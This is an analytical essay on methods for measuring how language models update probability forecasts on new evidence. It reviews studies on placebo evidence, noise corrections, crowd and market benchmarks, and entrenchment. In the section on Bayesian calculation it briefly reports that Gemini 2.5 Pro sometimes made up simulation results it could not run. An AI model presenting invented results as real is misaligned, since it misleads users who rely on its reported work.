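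Zeng and Zhang directly measured how much a model responds to different kinds of evidence. They gave Qwen3-8B the records of intensive care patients and asked for each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. Neutral evidence didn't change the estimate and redundant evidence changed it by an average of 0.74 points, while even subtle evidence of worsening raised it by 16. These placebo effects may be unusually small because the prompt included the model's previous assessment, which it could simply repeat. Zeng and Zhang also presumably ran the model with little or no randomness, since its answers to identical prompts differed by almost 10 points in Jhang's study.

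A good placebo is hard to choose. A balanced article about a possible coup may be weak evidence that a coup is more likely, because newspapers rarely discuss coups in stable countries. Subtracting its effect would remove part of a legitimate update. An unrelated article of the same length avoids this problem, but it doesn't control for the effect of mentioning the topic again. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used roughly this kind of placebo, a reminder that was about as long as the real one but gave only general instructions. For forecasts, the best placebo is probably an article that repeats facts already in the prompt, since it is on the topic and contains nothing new.

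### Evidence in pairs and in different orders

Jhang's measure of movement is half the gap between the model's answers after opposing pieces of evidence, so it doesn't require a placebo. In the Assad example, the answers were 42% and 27%, so the movement is 7.5 points. But a placebo is still necessary to show whether the model responds more strongly in one direction.

If two articles have the same date, half of the runs should present them in one order and half in the other. A rational forecaster would reach the same probability either way. If the model averages 44% when the article on the rebel advance comes last and 38% when the article on the government victory does, the order accounts for 6 points, and the average of 41% is a better estimate of the model's belief than either figure. Articles that report successive stages of one story should stay in order, because a report that the government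 has retaken a town makes little sense before the report that it lost the town.

Position within a sentence can matter too. Gibson and colleagues always gave Person B the weaker case and usually the more sympathetic description as well. To check that models weren't just favouring whoever came second, they ran a version with the descriptions swapped, and the shifts then tended to favour Person A.

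### Should the model see its last answer?

Gibson and colleagues tested the same added sentence both when the model could see its first recommendation and when it started afresh. The shifts differed significantly in 16 of 32 comparisons. Seeing the earlier answer made the shift towards Person B larger in 11 of these and smaller in the other five. GPT-5-mini accounted for five of the 11, while DeepSeek V4 Flash usually shifted less when it could see its earlier answer.

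Gibson and colleagues suggest that repeating a request with one extra sentence implies that the sentence should matter. That is plausible for the models that moved more, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek. Whatever the explanation, the same evidence affects a model differently in the two arrangements, so a study of people chatting with a model should keep the earlier answers in the model's context, and a study of automated forecasts should match whatever memory the forecasting system has.

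Showing a model its previous answer also lets random errors persist. Zeng and Zhang kept a patient's current data fixed and told the model that its previous risk estimate was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%. Each 10-point increase raised the new estimate by 3.05 points on average, and by 2.89 points in a second experiment on a different medical outcome. So if the earlier estimate was 10 points too high by chance, about 3 points of that error will remain in the next one. Giving some weight to an earlier estimate can still be sensible, since it might reflect information that the current data leave out.

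The researcher needs to run the whole sequence several times and treat each run as one observation. Repeating only the final question would miss this carried-over error, because every repeat would start from the same earlier answer.

### Separating the three sources of variation

Repeated readings make it easy to separate the variance due to wording from the variance due to sampling. In the worked example, the four answers to the same wording have a standard deviation of 5 points, or a sampling variance of 25. If the averages for the ten wordings have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, their variance is 42.25. Each is an average of four answers, so sampling accounts for 25/4, or 6.25, of that variance. The remaining 36 comes from the wording, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6 points.

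The same method shows whether the size of the model's update depends on the wording. Each wording's update is the difference between two averages of four answers, so sampling alone gives it a variance of 12.5. If the ten updates have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25, and half of that comes from real differences between wordings.

Estimating the variance due to evidence requires many questions, each with its own news. If the true updates have a standard deviation of 8 points across questions, the updates measured with the full design will have a standard deviation of 8.1. With only one reading before the news and one differently worded reading after it, the measured standard deviation would be 13.6, and nearly two thirds of the variance would come from wording and sampling.

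Jhang's repeated prompts allow a rough version of this calculation. For gpt-6.1-sol, the measured movement had a standard deviation of 15.3 points across scenes, and repeating the measurement changed it by 2.3 points on average. This implies that sampling accounted for about 2% of the variance, compared with 7 to 9% for the two small models. These estimates come from only 20 scenes, and since Jhang didn't paraphrase the prompts, some of the apparent variation between pieces of evidence may come from the wording.

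When sampling accounts for such a small share of the variance, a researcher who wants a model's average update across many questions gains little by repeating every prompt many times. With ten wordings, cutting the runs of each from four to one raises the variance of each measured update only from 65.25 to 69, while using a quarter of the answers. The researcher could then ask more questions and repeat just a few prompts, as Jhang did, to keep track of the noise.

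### Correcting streams that have only one reading per date

Many existing data sets have one reading per date, and nobody can go back and collect more. For such data, Akke and colleagues devised one correction for the false excess movement that random error creates and another for the false negative slope in the Martingale Score. (They report that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, noticed the bias during a search for bugs, but that its own solution did not fully remove it.)

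To correct the slope, they use a technique from economics called an instrumental variable. The previous reading is related to the present belief, but its random error has nothing to do with the error in the present reading or the next one. They therefore use it in place of the present reading when checking whether the next change is predictable:

corrected slope = Cov(next change, previous reading) / Cov(present reading, previous reading)

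Cov stands for covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. If the forecaster is rational, the previous reading can't predict the next change, so the numerator averages zero however noisy the readings are. The denominator must not be close to zero, or the result becomes unstable. The method therefore can't be used on a single question if the model's belief about it never changes, but this isn't a problem with many questions that have different probabilities.

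The correction for excess movement relies on the fact that a chance error pushes the changes before and after it in opposite directions. A rational forecaster's real changes don't follow each other in any predictable way, so the product of successive changes reveals the noise:

false excess movement per step = −2 × average of (change × preceding change)

Suppose the model's belief stays at 30% but its readings are 30%, 36% and 29%. The changes are +6 and −7 points, their product is −42, and the formula gives 84 squared points, or 0.0084 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correct figure is 0.005. One set of three readings is far too few for a reliable estimate, but the average over many sets approaches the correct figure. Akke and colleagues subtract this average from the measured excess movement per step, or subtract nothing if the average is negative.

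They tested both corrections on a simulated rational agent, adding about as much noise as they had estimated in their real data. Over 300 simulated runs, the corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to +0.002 and excess movement per step from +0.024 to −0.001. Neither corrected figure was distinguishable from zero. The corrections also worked in a second simulation with more beliefs close to 0 or 1, where errors can't be equally large in both directions.

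This is good evidence that the corrections stop a rational agent from looking irrational when the errors are independent. But the simulation included no errors that carry over from one reading to the next and no agent that really overreacts, and both can cause problems.

### Where the corrections go wrong

If the model sees its last answer and carries over 30% of each error, about the share that Zeng and Zhang's experiment implies, then by the formulas each correction leaves about 30% of the false signal in place. If it carried over 60%, about 60% would remain. In Akke and colleagues' study, each prompt contained the results of experiments the model had chosen earlier, so a chance error could have influenced later beliefs there too.

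The movement correction can also remove real overreaction. Suppose a model overreacts to each week's headlines, and its belief returns to its earlier level by the following week. Random error produces the same pattern, so the correction and the corrected slope both subtract all of this movement. Augenblick and Rabin note that the relation between successive changes is probably a better test than theirs for overreaction that reverses in the next period. Akke and colleagues treat the same relation as a measure of noise.

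This matters most for a model that sees only the newest search results at each date, because the correction would treat most of its excess movement as noise. Akke and colleagues' models had all the earlier results in their prompts, so the problem was probably smaller. It would also have led them to understate overreaction, and they still concluded that models overreact.

A smaller drawback is that the correction can take excess movement further from zero, contrary to what Akke and colleagues say. Never subtracting a negative amount only guarantees that the correction can't increase excess movement. If excess movement is already negative, as it would be for an entrenched model, subtracting a positive amount makes it more negative.

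Repeating the readings on each date can help distinguish noise from temporary overreaction. Random errors differ between runs on the same date, but an overreaction to that date's news affects all the runs. Suppose that changes between successive single readings imply 50 squared points of false excess movement per step, and repeated readings on the same date have a standard deviation of 3 points. Noise then accounts for 2 × 9, or 18, of the 50. The other 32, or 2 × 16, must come from real swings in the model's answers, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

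Two complete, separately run streams would allow an even simpler correction. The excess movement of one step is (2p − 1)(p − p′), and noise causes a bias because the same reading p appears in both brackets. A researcher could take the p in the first bracket from stream B and both readings in the second bracket from stream A. The errors in the two brackets would then be unrelated and their product would average zero, so there would be no bias to estimate. Overreaction that occurs in both streams would stay in the result, while errors that carry over within one stream would not bias it. The same idea works for the slope, using B's present reading to predict A's next change and the covariance of A's and B's present readings as the denominator. Statisticians often use repeated measurements in this way, but its use on forecast streams is a proposal.

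### Rounding and answers near 0 or 100%

If a model rounds its answers to the nearest 5%, the rounding can hide a real update or exaggerate a small one. If its belief goes from 33 to 37%, it answers 35% both times. If it goes from 32 to 33%, the answer jumps from 30 to 35%. Averaging answers across different wordings helps. Each wording shifts the answer by a different amount before rounding, so as the belief changes, some answers cross a rounding boundary before others, and the average follows the belief more closely. Repeating the same prompt doesn't help if the model gives the same rounded answer every time.

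Coarser rounding causes larger errors. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 1 or 2 points changed total movement by about 0.2% or less, but rounding to the nearest 10 increased it by 9%.

Asking for a more detailed answer can reveal small updates, both correct and incorrect, that a single probability misses. When Jhang asked OLMo-2 for a single probability, new evidence left 29% of its answers unchanged. When he asked for five weighted estimates, the unchanged share fell to about 1%, but updates in the wrong direction rose from 16 or 17% to about 40%.

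The same evidence should move a probability less when it is already near 0 or 100%. Zeng and Zhang allowed for this by dividing each change by the largest change possible in that direction, so a rise from 80 to 90% counts as half of the possible increase. The adjustment reversed one of their results. Subtle evidence of worsening had moved estimates 4.8 points further than matched evidence of improvement, but after the adjustment the evidence of improvement had a slightly larger effect.

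Dividing by the available room can itself make a rational forecaster look biased. Suppose a forecaster at 80% receives evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The forecast should rise to 94%. Equally strong evidence against the event should lower it to 50%. The rise uses 71% of the room above 80%, while the fall uses only 38% of the room below it.

Odds solve this problem, because the evidence multiplies them by four in one case and divides them by four in the other. But they exaggerate noise near the ends of the scale. Going from 1 to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 33 to 50%, and an answer of 0 or 100% can't be used. Questions where the model's initial answer is between about 20 and 80% mostly avoid these difficulties, although a test of excess movement also needs starting points well away from 50%.

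### Evidence that gives away the outcome

A model that saw an event's outcome in training will update little on news about it, and that small update will look like resistance to evidence or well-informed confidence. Yuan and colleagues did not know exactly when their models' training data ended, so they used only questions posted after October 2023. Comparing the same model's forecasts before and after it reads the news doesn't remove the problem, because a model that already gives the outcome a 98% probability can barely raise it.

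Leaked evidence usually has the opposite effect. If an article includes a sentence that an editor added after Assad's fate was known, the model may jump from 30% to 99%, and the jump will look like excellent updating. The date printed on an article can't be relied on to prevent this. In Lu and Zhang's collection of 17.4 million articles, the printed dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. They instead used the date when a web crawler saved each article, and confirmed that none of the 10,000 articles they checked came from after the forecast date.

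Researchers can also leak the outcome by choosing evidence with hindsight. If they know that a government fell, they can easily pick the reports that turned out to matter, and a model that believes every report will then seem to have good judgement. Choosing articles by a fixed rule, such as taking the top search result for each date, prevents this. Researchers can also check whether updates after placebo articles predict the outcomes. If so, the placebo texts or the way they were chosen probably reveals the answer.

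## Do language models move too little or too much on new evidence?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions. Yuan and colleagues compared small models with a crowd of human forecasters and concluded that the models moved too little. Akke and colleagues studied five much stronger models as they chose scientific experiments, and concluded that the models moved too much. The two studies used different models, different kinds of evidence, and different ways of deciding how large the right update was.

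The choice of standard alone can change the answer. Suppose a model forecasts a 30% chance that Assad will fall, then raises it to 40% after reading an article about him. If a human crowd's forecast has risen from 30% to 55% since the question opened, the model seems to have moved too little. Suppose the model also estimates that such an article is twice as likely to appear if Assad is going to fall. Bayes' rule then gives 46%, so the model has moved too little by its own estimate as well. But if the article is actually only 1.2 times as likely in that case, the forecast should have risen only to 34%, and the model moved too much.

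### Compared with a human crowd

EvolveCast, a test by Yuan and colleagues, has 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news headline. The questions come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. The researchers used new comments on a question as signs that something might have changed. For each comment, they searched for articles from the week before it and kept the one that most resembled it. For each pair, they compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the crowd's.

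They concluded that models often moved in the right direction but not far enough. Their figures don't support the claim about direction very well. They sorted every change into up, down or no change, and the models' stated scores matched the crowd's direction only 22 to 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement rose to as much as 49% when they asked the models directly which way the news should move the forecast, so the models evidently recognised more than their scores showed. The coarse 1-to-10 scale may be part of the problem, since even a small change in the crowd's forecast counted as up or down.

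The evidence that the updates were too small is also indirect. The typical difference between a model's change and the crowd's was 15 or 16 points, but that figure doesn't show whether the model moved too little or too much. Better evidence comes from the two larger reasoning models, which strongly favoured "no change" when asked only for the direction. But even this caution was fragile. When given all the headlines since the question opened, the model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) wrongly answered "up" 278 times when the crowd had not moved, compared with 221 times when given only the latest headlines. Lu and Zhang's balanced articles also raised forecasts, so adding text may have had a similar effect here.

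The crowd is also an imperfect standard because its change covers the whole period from the question's opening to the date of the headline and reflects everything people learned in that time, while the model saw only one headline. A perfect forecaster with only that headline should usually move less than the crowd did. This can't be the full explanation, because giving the models all the headlines made the two larger models agree with the crowd slightly less often (32% instead of 35%, and 30% instead of 34%). But the later date in the second prompt may also have hidden some of the models' response to encouraging news.

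The models' and the crowd's updates are also not measured on quite the same scale. The paper's formula for the crowd's confidence turns a rise from 50 to 90% into a rise from 50 to 70%. This makes the crowd's larger forecasts look more moderate, so it doesn't explain why the models seemed too cautious, but it does make the sizes harder to compare. The crowd's updates can also be wrong. The tournament forecasters whom Augenblick and Rabin studied moved about 20% too much. Averaging many people's forecasts should remove some individual errors, but it doesn't guarantee a correct update.

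EvolveCast tested only models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Versions trained to reason before answering did better than ordinary ones, with 35% agreement against 26% at 7 billion parameters. The study is therefore decent evidence that small models follow news poorly, but weak evidence that language models in general respond to it too little.

### Compared with a prediction market

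*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports similar caution in stronger models. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news sources and current market prices. In a sample of 100 events, the models usually gave less extreme probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely approached 100% even when the market was nearly certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price, while Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above it when the price was around 50 or 60%.

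Yang and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to act on strong evidence, but the comparison includes only outcomes that happened. For those outcomes, a forecaster who knows less will look more cautious even if they use everything they know. In the earlier example, Ben's average forecast for the five events that happened was 68% and Ana's was 50%. Ana didn't underreact, because she had no information that distinguished one question from another.

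The models could also see the market's price in the prompt, so the comparison shows how far they departed from that price, not how they would have responded to the news alone. Departing from it was not necessarily a mistake. Across all 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a lower calibration error than the market (0.042 versus 0.069) and almost the same Brier score (0.184 versus 0.187). Llama 4 Scout's Brier score was clearly worse, at 0.219.

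Prophet Arena also took forecasts at several times before each event ended. Several leading models did better than the market when the outcome was far off, but the market overtook them as the outcome got closer. Yang and colleagues think the market absorbs breaking news faster. The models may have updated poorly, but they may equally have lacked the information they needed. Every model depended on what a separate search system had found, and 76% of the events were sports. Traders can change their bets while watching a match, but a model can't update on a score it hasn't been given.

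### Compared with the model's own probabilities

Another approach avoids human judgement altogether by testing whether a model's probabilities fit together. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text. In one example, somebody's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that this person prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured three things separately:

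- how likely the model considered each author before the evidence;
- how likely it considered the evidence for a fan of each author;
- how likely it considered each author after the evidence.

The second of these gives the strength of the evidence, which determines how far the odds between the two authors should move. Imran and colleagues compared this expected change with the actual change for 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and pairs of options. They used logarithms so that multiplying the odds by four and dividing them by four count as equally large changes.

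Larger models were more consistent. The correlation between expected and actual updates ranged from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Across all the models, it rose with the logarithm of parameter count (a correlation of 0.91). The larger models moved in the expected direction about 75% of the time, compared with 64% for the smallest.

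Every model moved less than its own probabilities implied. In the ten models with figures in the paper, the actual change was only 0.30 to 0.48 units for each unit of expected change. At those rates, evidence that should raise a forecast from 50% to 80% would raise it only to between about 60% and 66%.

This looks like strong evidence of underreaction, but measurement error could account for some of the apparent effect. The probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so the expected updates contain errors, which flatten the slope. If half of the variance in the expected updates were random error, a model that updated perfectly would still have a slope of 0.5. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was smaller when the evidence sentence was improbable, which also suggests that wording plays a part. They tested only models trained to continue text, without the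 later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) applied a similar standard to GPT-4o and a Claude model, and found that their updated beliefs were close to those implied by their own earlier answers. In one experiment, however, for 99% of GPT-4o's answers and 96% of Claude's, the evidence was impossible under one of the two explanations. Bayes' rule then gives the other explanation a probability of 100%, whatever the starting belief, so these cases show very little about how models handle uncertain evidence.

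### Stronger models that moved too much

Akke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven sets of published experimental results from chemistry, biology and materials science. In one, the models had to find the best of 1,728 combinations of a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature. They chose five experiments at a time for ten rounds, starting with no results. After each round, the researchers looked up the results and added them to the prompt.

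To test whether prior knowledge affects updating, the researchers used three prompts with progressively less chemical information. The first described the chemistry fully. The second replaced the names of ingredients with labels such as "ligand_1" but usually kept their chemical properties. The third removed the chemistry altogether, so a model might choose among cars such as a Lamborghini, or trees such as a birch, without any information about what the scores measured.

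The researchers estimated the models' beliefs on six of the seven data sets, leaving out the metal catalysts because the models' beliefs about mixtures were too hard to estimate. The six data sets gave 13,484 pieces of reasoning from 1,350 runs. The models overreacted in all three conditions. Even after the corrections for noise, excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative at every step.

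The models' beliefs moved about three times as much on the first results as on later ones. Even a rational experimenter learns most from the first data, but these first updates were larger than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Akke and colleagues think the first results largely overwrote the models' prior beliefs. Later updates were closer to the rational amount.

Hiding the chemistry made little difference to how much the models overreacted. It should have reduced the problem if they overreacted because they were too ready to abandon their chemical knowledge. The comparison is well designed because the models faced the same underlying results under every prompt.

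"Overreacting to evidence" may not be the right description, because the models may have responded too much to which experiments were in the prompt and too little to what those experiments had found. They kept choosing experiments similar to the ones listed, which Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. Two of the models made much more varied choices when the researchers replaced the list of past experiments with a statistical tool trained on the same data. Akke and colleagues also discuss a 2025 experiment by Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in which open-source models performed no worse when the results were shuffled among the experiments. Akke and colleagues suggest that the shuffled list kept the models focused on the same experiments.

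### What inferred beliefs can show

This study inferred the models' beliefs from their reasoning and from their choices, without asking for probabilities. Both methods showed overreaction, so the result doesn't depend only on emphatic language in the reasoning. The methods aren't fully independent, because the judge that inferred beliefs from the reasoning could often see the choices there. But it didn't simply copy them, since in 35% of rounds the models never tried an option that the judge had rated most likely to be best.

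A model's choices depend on its plans as well as its beliefs. Suppose a model assigns solvent A a 50% chance of being the best of three. It may first try all three equally to learn more, then use only A to get good results. A belief inferred from these choices will jump sharply in favour of A, even if the model's actual belief has hardly changed. This could add to the large movement at the first step. The model's written reasoning should help here, because it can show that the model is trying a solvent only to learn about it.

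The excess movement could also come from initial overconfidence. Akke and colleagues compared the judge's estimates with the full experimental data and found signs of overconfidence, but couldn't tell whether it came from the models or the judge. Their comparison was also rough, because they counted a third of the options as good, while the beliefs about which option was best had to add up to 100%. With 20 amino acids to choose from, the average belief is 5%, so even perfect beliefs would look badly calibrated.

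The study therefore shows that the models' apparent beliefs moved more than a rational agent's would, but not whether this was mainly because the models misinterpreted the data or because they were too confident at the start. It also doesn't show that the readings misrepresented what the models believed, since, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out, an agent can truthfully report beliefs that break the rules of probability.

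### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick and colleagues found that people move too far on weak signals and not far enough on strong ones. The proposed explanation is that people are unsure how informative a signal is, so they treat it as closer to average strength than it is. A forecaster who does this would overreact to a rumour and underreact to an official announcement. If language models share this tendency, the conclusions that they move too little and too much could both be true.

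Akke and colleagues write that language models reproduce this pattern, but the study they cite, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), bears on it only indirectly. It gave twelve models from 2023 and 2024 a set of classic psychology questions, ten of them about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered all ten rationally, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so for eight. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro for two. The questions are well known, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

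Bini and colleagues also had six of the models forecast a series in which each number depended partly on the one before and partly on chance. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash treated the latest number as more informative than it was, while larger models from the same companies were close to correct.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) come closer to testing signal strength in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*. They gave Qwen3-32B the same kind of task with six levels of persistence, which is how much of each value carries over to the next. The latest value is no help in predicting the next one when persistence is 0, and is the best available forecast when persistence is 1. The model forecast each value two periods ahead and then one period ahead, and the researchers checked whether its revisions predicted its errors.

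The model's forecasts overreacted at every level of persistence. At a persistence of 0, the coefficient was −0.456, so when the model raised its forecast by 10 units, the actual value fell short of the new forecast by about 4.6 units on average. The coefficient moved steadily toward zero as persistence rose, reaching −0.260 at a persistence of 1. The model seemed to overreact most when the latest value was least informative, as people do in the same task.

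But random variation could produce much of that difference. A model could correctly treat a series as pure chance and forecast its long-run average every time, with an independent random error of variance σ² added to each forecast. The newest error is added to the revision and subtracted from the actual value minus the forecast, so the covariance between these two quantities is −σ². The revision also contains the previous forecast's error, so its variance is 2σ². The coefficient is therefore −σ²/2σ², or −0.5, however small the errors are. This is close to the −0.456 that Gao and colleagues found.

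Noise is a poorer explanation for the result at a persistence of 1, because an otherwise rational model would need errors about three quarters as large as the series' own random shocks to produce a coefficient of −0.260. So the model probably did overreact there, even though the latest value was highly informative and people tend to underreact to strong signals.

The researchers' other experiment gives better evidence of overreaction to weak signals. Qwen3-32B forecast monthly returns for S&P 500 companies from their previous twelve monthly returns, without being given company names or dates. For each extra percentage point in the latest month's return, it raised its forecast by about 0.39 points. Random forecast errors wouldn't produce this pattern, because they would be unrelated to past returns. After the researchers trained the model on the returns that followed, the figure became −0.12,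 which suggests that the original response was in the wrong direction as well as too large.

A courtroom experiment in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also varied the strength of evidence. Larger models' probabilities of guilt correlated moderately with the correct probabilities, and smaller models' correlated less. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of a conviction fell sharply. The paper calls this a primacy bias, in which models discount weak evidence that arrives late, but given the sharp fall, it seems more likely that the models gave the weak evidence too much weight. The order of the evidence shouldn't have affected the result, and telling the models to follow Bayes' rule didn't fix this.

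### Calculating an update and judging the evidence

Some of these errors disappear when a model knows exactly how strong the evidence is. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. They told the models how common each protein was and how likely it was to produce each result, so the correct update could be calculated.

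Without reasoning, all five models tested made large errors. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came very close to the correct probabilities, regardless of the number of experiments. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

The researchers then made the calculation too hard to do exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method needed, but when it had no way to run one, it sometimes made up the results. When it could write and run code, it came close to the correct answer.

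Good models can therefore follow Bayes' rule when they are given the numbers, but news rarely includes them. A forecaster who reads about a rebel advance has to judge how often such advances precede a government's fall, and if that judgement is wrong, the update will be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. Jhang's everyday scenes also left this judgement to the models, but there was no correct update size to compare theirs with.

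Filbry and colleagues found that asking about related events in separate conversations, as many experiments do, is another source of error. The answers broke basic rules of probability more than half of the time for almost every model and rule. When they asked in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in only one of 30. Yuan and colleagues and Imran and colleagues both used separate conversations, so some of the apparent faulty updating in their studies may be inconsistency between conversations.

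### Can the findings be reconciled?

Signal strength doesn't explain the main disagreement. People tend to overreact to weak evidence, and a single headline is usually weak evidence, so if the models in EvolveCast behaved like people, they should have moved too much. Models in Prophet Arena were cautious when the market was nearly certain, which does fit the human pattern, but that study didn't measure how far any model moved in response to a particular piece of news.

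Whether a model moves too little or too much may depend more on whether it receives new data than on what it already knows. Earlier research had found entrenchment when models reasoned about familiar subjects without new data, and overreaction when they had data but little relevant knowledge. Akke and colleagues suggested that prior knowledge might contribute to this difference, but in their own results models overreacted with and without it, which counts against knowledge as the deciding factor. A model that only keeps reasoning can become more convinced of its first opinion, while one that receives new results can give them too much weight.

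Larger models update more consistently, but size doesn't determine whether a model moves too little or too much. The small models that Imran and colleagues tested moved too little, while the smaller models that Bini and colleagues tested on number series gave too much weight to the latest value. In EvolveCast, the smallest reasoning model updated erratically and the larger ones tended not to move. The five models that Akke and colleagues tested were far more capable than any of these, and all of them overreacted.

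The choice of standard explains more than any of these factors. EvolveCast compares a model's change with that of a crowd that had usually learned more. Imran and colleagues compare it with the change implied by the model's own probabilities. The excess movement test checks whether the model's beliefs moved more in total than the fall in uncertainty allowed. A model can fail this last test and still respond too weakly to each piece of news, like the overconfident forecaster in the earlier example. The findings are therefore compatible, but they don't show that small models underreact and large ones overreact, because nobody has put both through the same test.

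A better experiment would give current models evidence of known strength without telling them what that strength is. For example, researchers could collect old predictions from many political commentators and work out how often each had been right. A model would forecast an event, read one commentator's view with a short description of that person's record, and forecast again. The description would be in words, because a reasoning model given the success rate as a number could calculate the answer instead of judging how much the opinion was worth. The researchers could then check whether the model trusted the poor commentators too much and the good ones too little.

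## Do update patterns predict which models are accurate?

Update size was useful in the tournament because it predicted how accurate people would be on other questions. A model's updates can serve the same purpose only if some pattern in them correlates with accuracy across many models. He et al. come closest to showing such a correlation. Their Martingale Score measures whether a model's reasoning pushes it further towards its initial opinion, and they report that models with worse scores forecast less accurately.

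### What the Martingale Score measures

He and colleagues collected many belief changes from models' reasoning and fitted a line through them:

belief change = constant + Martingale Score × belief before the change

A rational forecaster's score should be zero by the martingale property. A positive score indicates entrenchment, where high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, while a negative score means beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

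They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two Llama 4 models (Maverick and Scout) and two DeepSeek models (V3 and R1) on three kinds of problem. The first was forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The second was opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views they hold strongly and invite others to argue against them. The third was deciding whether to accept papers submitted to a machine learning conference, based on their abstracts and reviews.

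On each problem, a model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It received no special instruction, an instruction to be critical of its own opinion, or an instruction to "exclusively emphasize arguments in favor of your existing belief".

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, problem and instruction had positive scores, and 48 of these were statistically significant. With debate, 12 of the 18 scores on forecasting questions were negative, but none of the 18 was distinguishable from zero.

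The table averages the published step-by-step scores over the six models.

| Instruction | Forecasting | Opinions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Be critical of your opinion | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Argue only for your opinion | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

These small numbers apply to every step. The forecasting average is 0.037, so a belief 30 points above average tends to rise about 1.1 points more per step than an average belief. Most problems seem to have taken five or six steps of reasoning. If the drift is away from 50%, a belief that started at 80% would reach about 87% over that many steps.

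### Other ways to get a positive score

Readout noise can't explain the positive scores, because independent errors lower the slope. He et al. didn't correct for noise, so the true drift may be larger than they report.

However, changes in wording could explain them. People often write cautiously at the start of an argument and firmly at the end, and models may have learned to do the same. Suppose a model's belief stays at 80%, but the judge estimates it at 79% from one step and 80% from the next, which is worded more firmly. On another question, the belief stays at 20%, but the judge's estimate goes from 21% to 20%. These two changes in the judge's estimates alone would give a slope of 0.034, almost as large as the average for forecasting.

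The judging method could also have raised the scores. GPT-4o received all the steps of an argument in one list and was told to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones, but it may not have ignored the conclusion. Suppose a model starts two questions at 50% and ends at 80% on one and 20% on the other. A judge that has seen both endings might rate the starts as 52% and 48%. The higher start then goes with the rise and the lower start with the fall, so the changes look predictable when they weren't. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent this.

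It's also unclear whose belief the judge was rating. The instructions asked GPT-4o for its own probability "as an independent third-party observer", starting before it had read any of the reasoning, so the score may partly measure how one-sided arguments affect GPT-4o. This might explain the strange zero in the table. A model that argues only for its own opinion should look more entrenched, but in paper review three of the six models had negative scores under that instruction, the only negative step-by-step scores in the study. If a model argued hard for rejecting a paper that GPT-4o had initially rated highly, GPT-4o's rating would fall, and the score would be negative however entrenched the model was.

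Even a real drift away from 50% isn't always a fault in the reasoning. A model that starts near 50% may become more confident because its reasoning produced good arguments. He et al. found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so the drift can't have been entirely harmful.

### Did entrenched models forecast worse?

To see whether entrenchment goes with inaccuracy, He and colleagues plotted one point for each combination of model, instruction and reasoning style, each tested on more than 100 questions. Combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. With step-by-step reasoning, the fitted line runs from a Brier score slightly better than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero to one worse than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04.

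Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the comparison is mostly between forecasters who knew very little. For them, any move away from 50% worsens the score. Someone who is right half the time scores 0.26 by answering 60% and 0.29 by answering 70%. Someone who is right 80% of the time scores 0.20 at 60% and 0.17 at 70%, so the same drift would improve the score. The association might therefore disappear or reverse among models that forecast well but too cautiously.

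In a third of the setups, the model was also told to argue only for its existing opinion. In forecasting, that instruction doubled the average score, and the reasoning it produced brought beliefs no closer to the truth. But a model barred from mentioning opposing arguments would probably forecast badly whether or not its beliefs drifted. The result shows that a bad instruction can worsen both entrenchment and accuracy. It does not establish the causal link between them that He and colleagues say they demonstrated.

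The study reports that the association remained in regressions that controlled for the model, the instruction, the type of problem and the style of reasoning. This makes it less likely that the instruction explains the whole association. But a regression that controls for the model compares each model with itself under different conditions, so it can't show whether the score identifies the more accurate models. The study has only six cases for testing that.

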